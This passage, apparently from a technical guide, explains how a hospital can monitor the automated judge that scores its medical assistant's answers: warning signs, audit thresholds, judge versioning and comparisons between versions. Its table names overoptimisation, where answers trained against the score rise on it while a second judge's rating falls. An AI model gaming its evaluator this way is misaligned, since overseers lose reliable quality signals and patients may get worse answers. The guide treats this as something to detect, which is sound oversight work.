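| The acceptance rate moves by more than chance | A better or worse assistant, or a less accurate quality model | Audit accepted and rejected answers |
| The score rises while a second judge's score falls | Overoptimisation | Return to an earlier version and label the optimised answers |
| Many drafts share the top score | A score too coarse for the current assistant | Add finer ratings or harder criteria |
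| Referrals cluster around a new drug | Unfamiliar questions | Label answers about that drug |
| Rereading changes old verdicts in one direction | A new standard | Relabel the affected answers |

Waiting for these signs is risky when the hospital already knows that something will change, so it should collect new labels before it releases a new version of the assistant, increases the number of drafts, trains against the score or adopts new guidance. Between such events, it should audit regularly and decide in advance how many bad answers will prompt relabelling. At the current threshold, 200 accepted answers should include about 7 bad ones. If the hospital relabels whenever it finds 14 or more, it will relabel needlessly after about 1% of audits. It will catch a rise to 8% bad answers in the first audit about three-quarters of the time, and usually by the second.

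Each quality model needs a version number that changes whenever anything affecting its verdicts changes, including its weights, prompt, calibration and threshold. If it runs on a vendor's language model, an update to that model also counts as a new version. Raw scores from different versions aren't comparable, because a 0.8 from one may mean the same as a 0.7 from another. Calibrating each version on recent expert labels gives their scores the same meaning, although two calibrated versions can still disagree about individual answers.

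Before switching, the team should run the old and new versions of the judge on the same stored answers. Suppose the reported acceptance rate rises from 84% to 87% in the month of the switch. If the new version also accepts 87% of the previous month's answers, the whole increase comes from the change of judge, not from an improvement in the assistant. The hospital can then rescore its older answers so that the trend uses one version throughout. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a retrained judge usually loses little accuracy on older responses, but the team should check this on its old test set, after the pharmacists have corrected any outdated labels. It should also reserve part of each new batch of labels for testing. It should report the old and new test results separately, because a combined figure could stay steady while the judge became better on last year's answers and worse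 on this year's.
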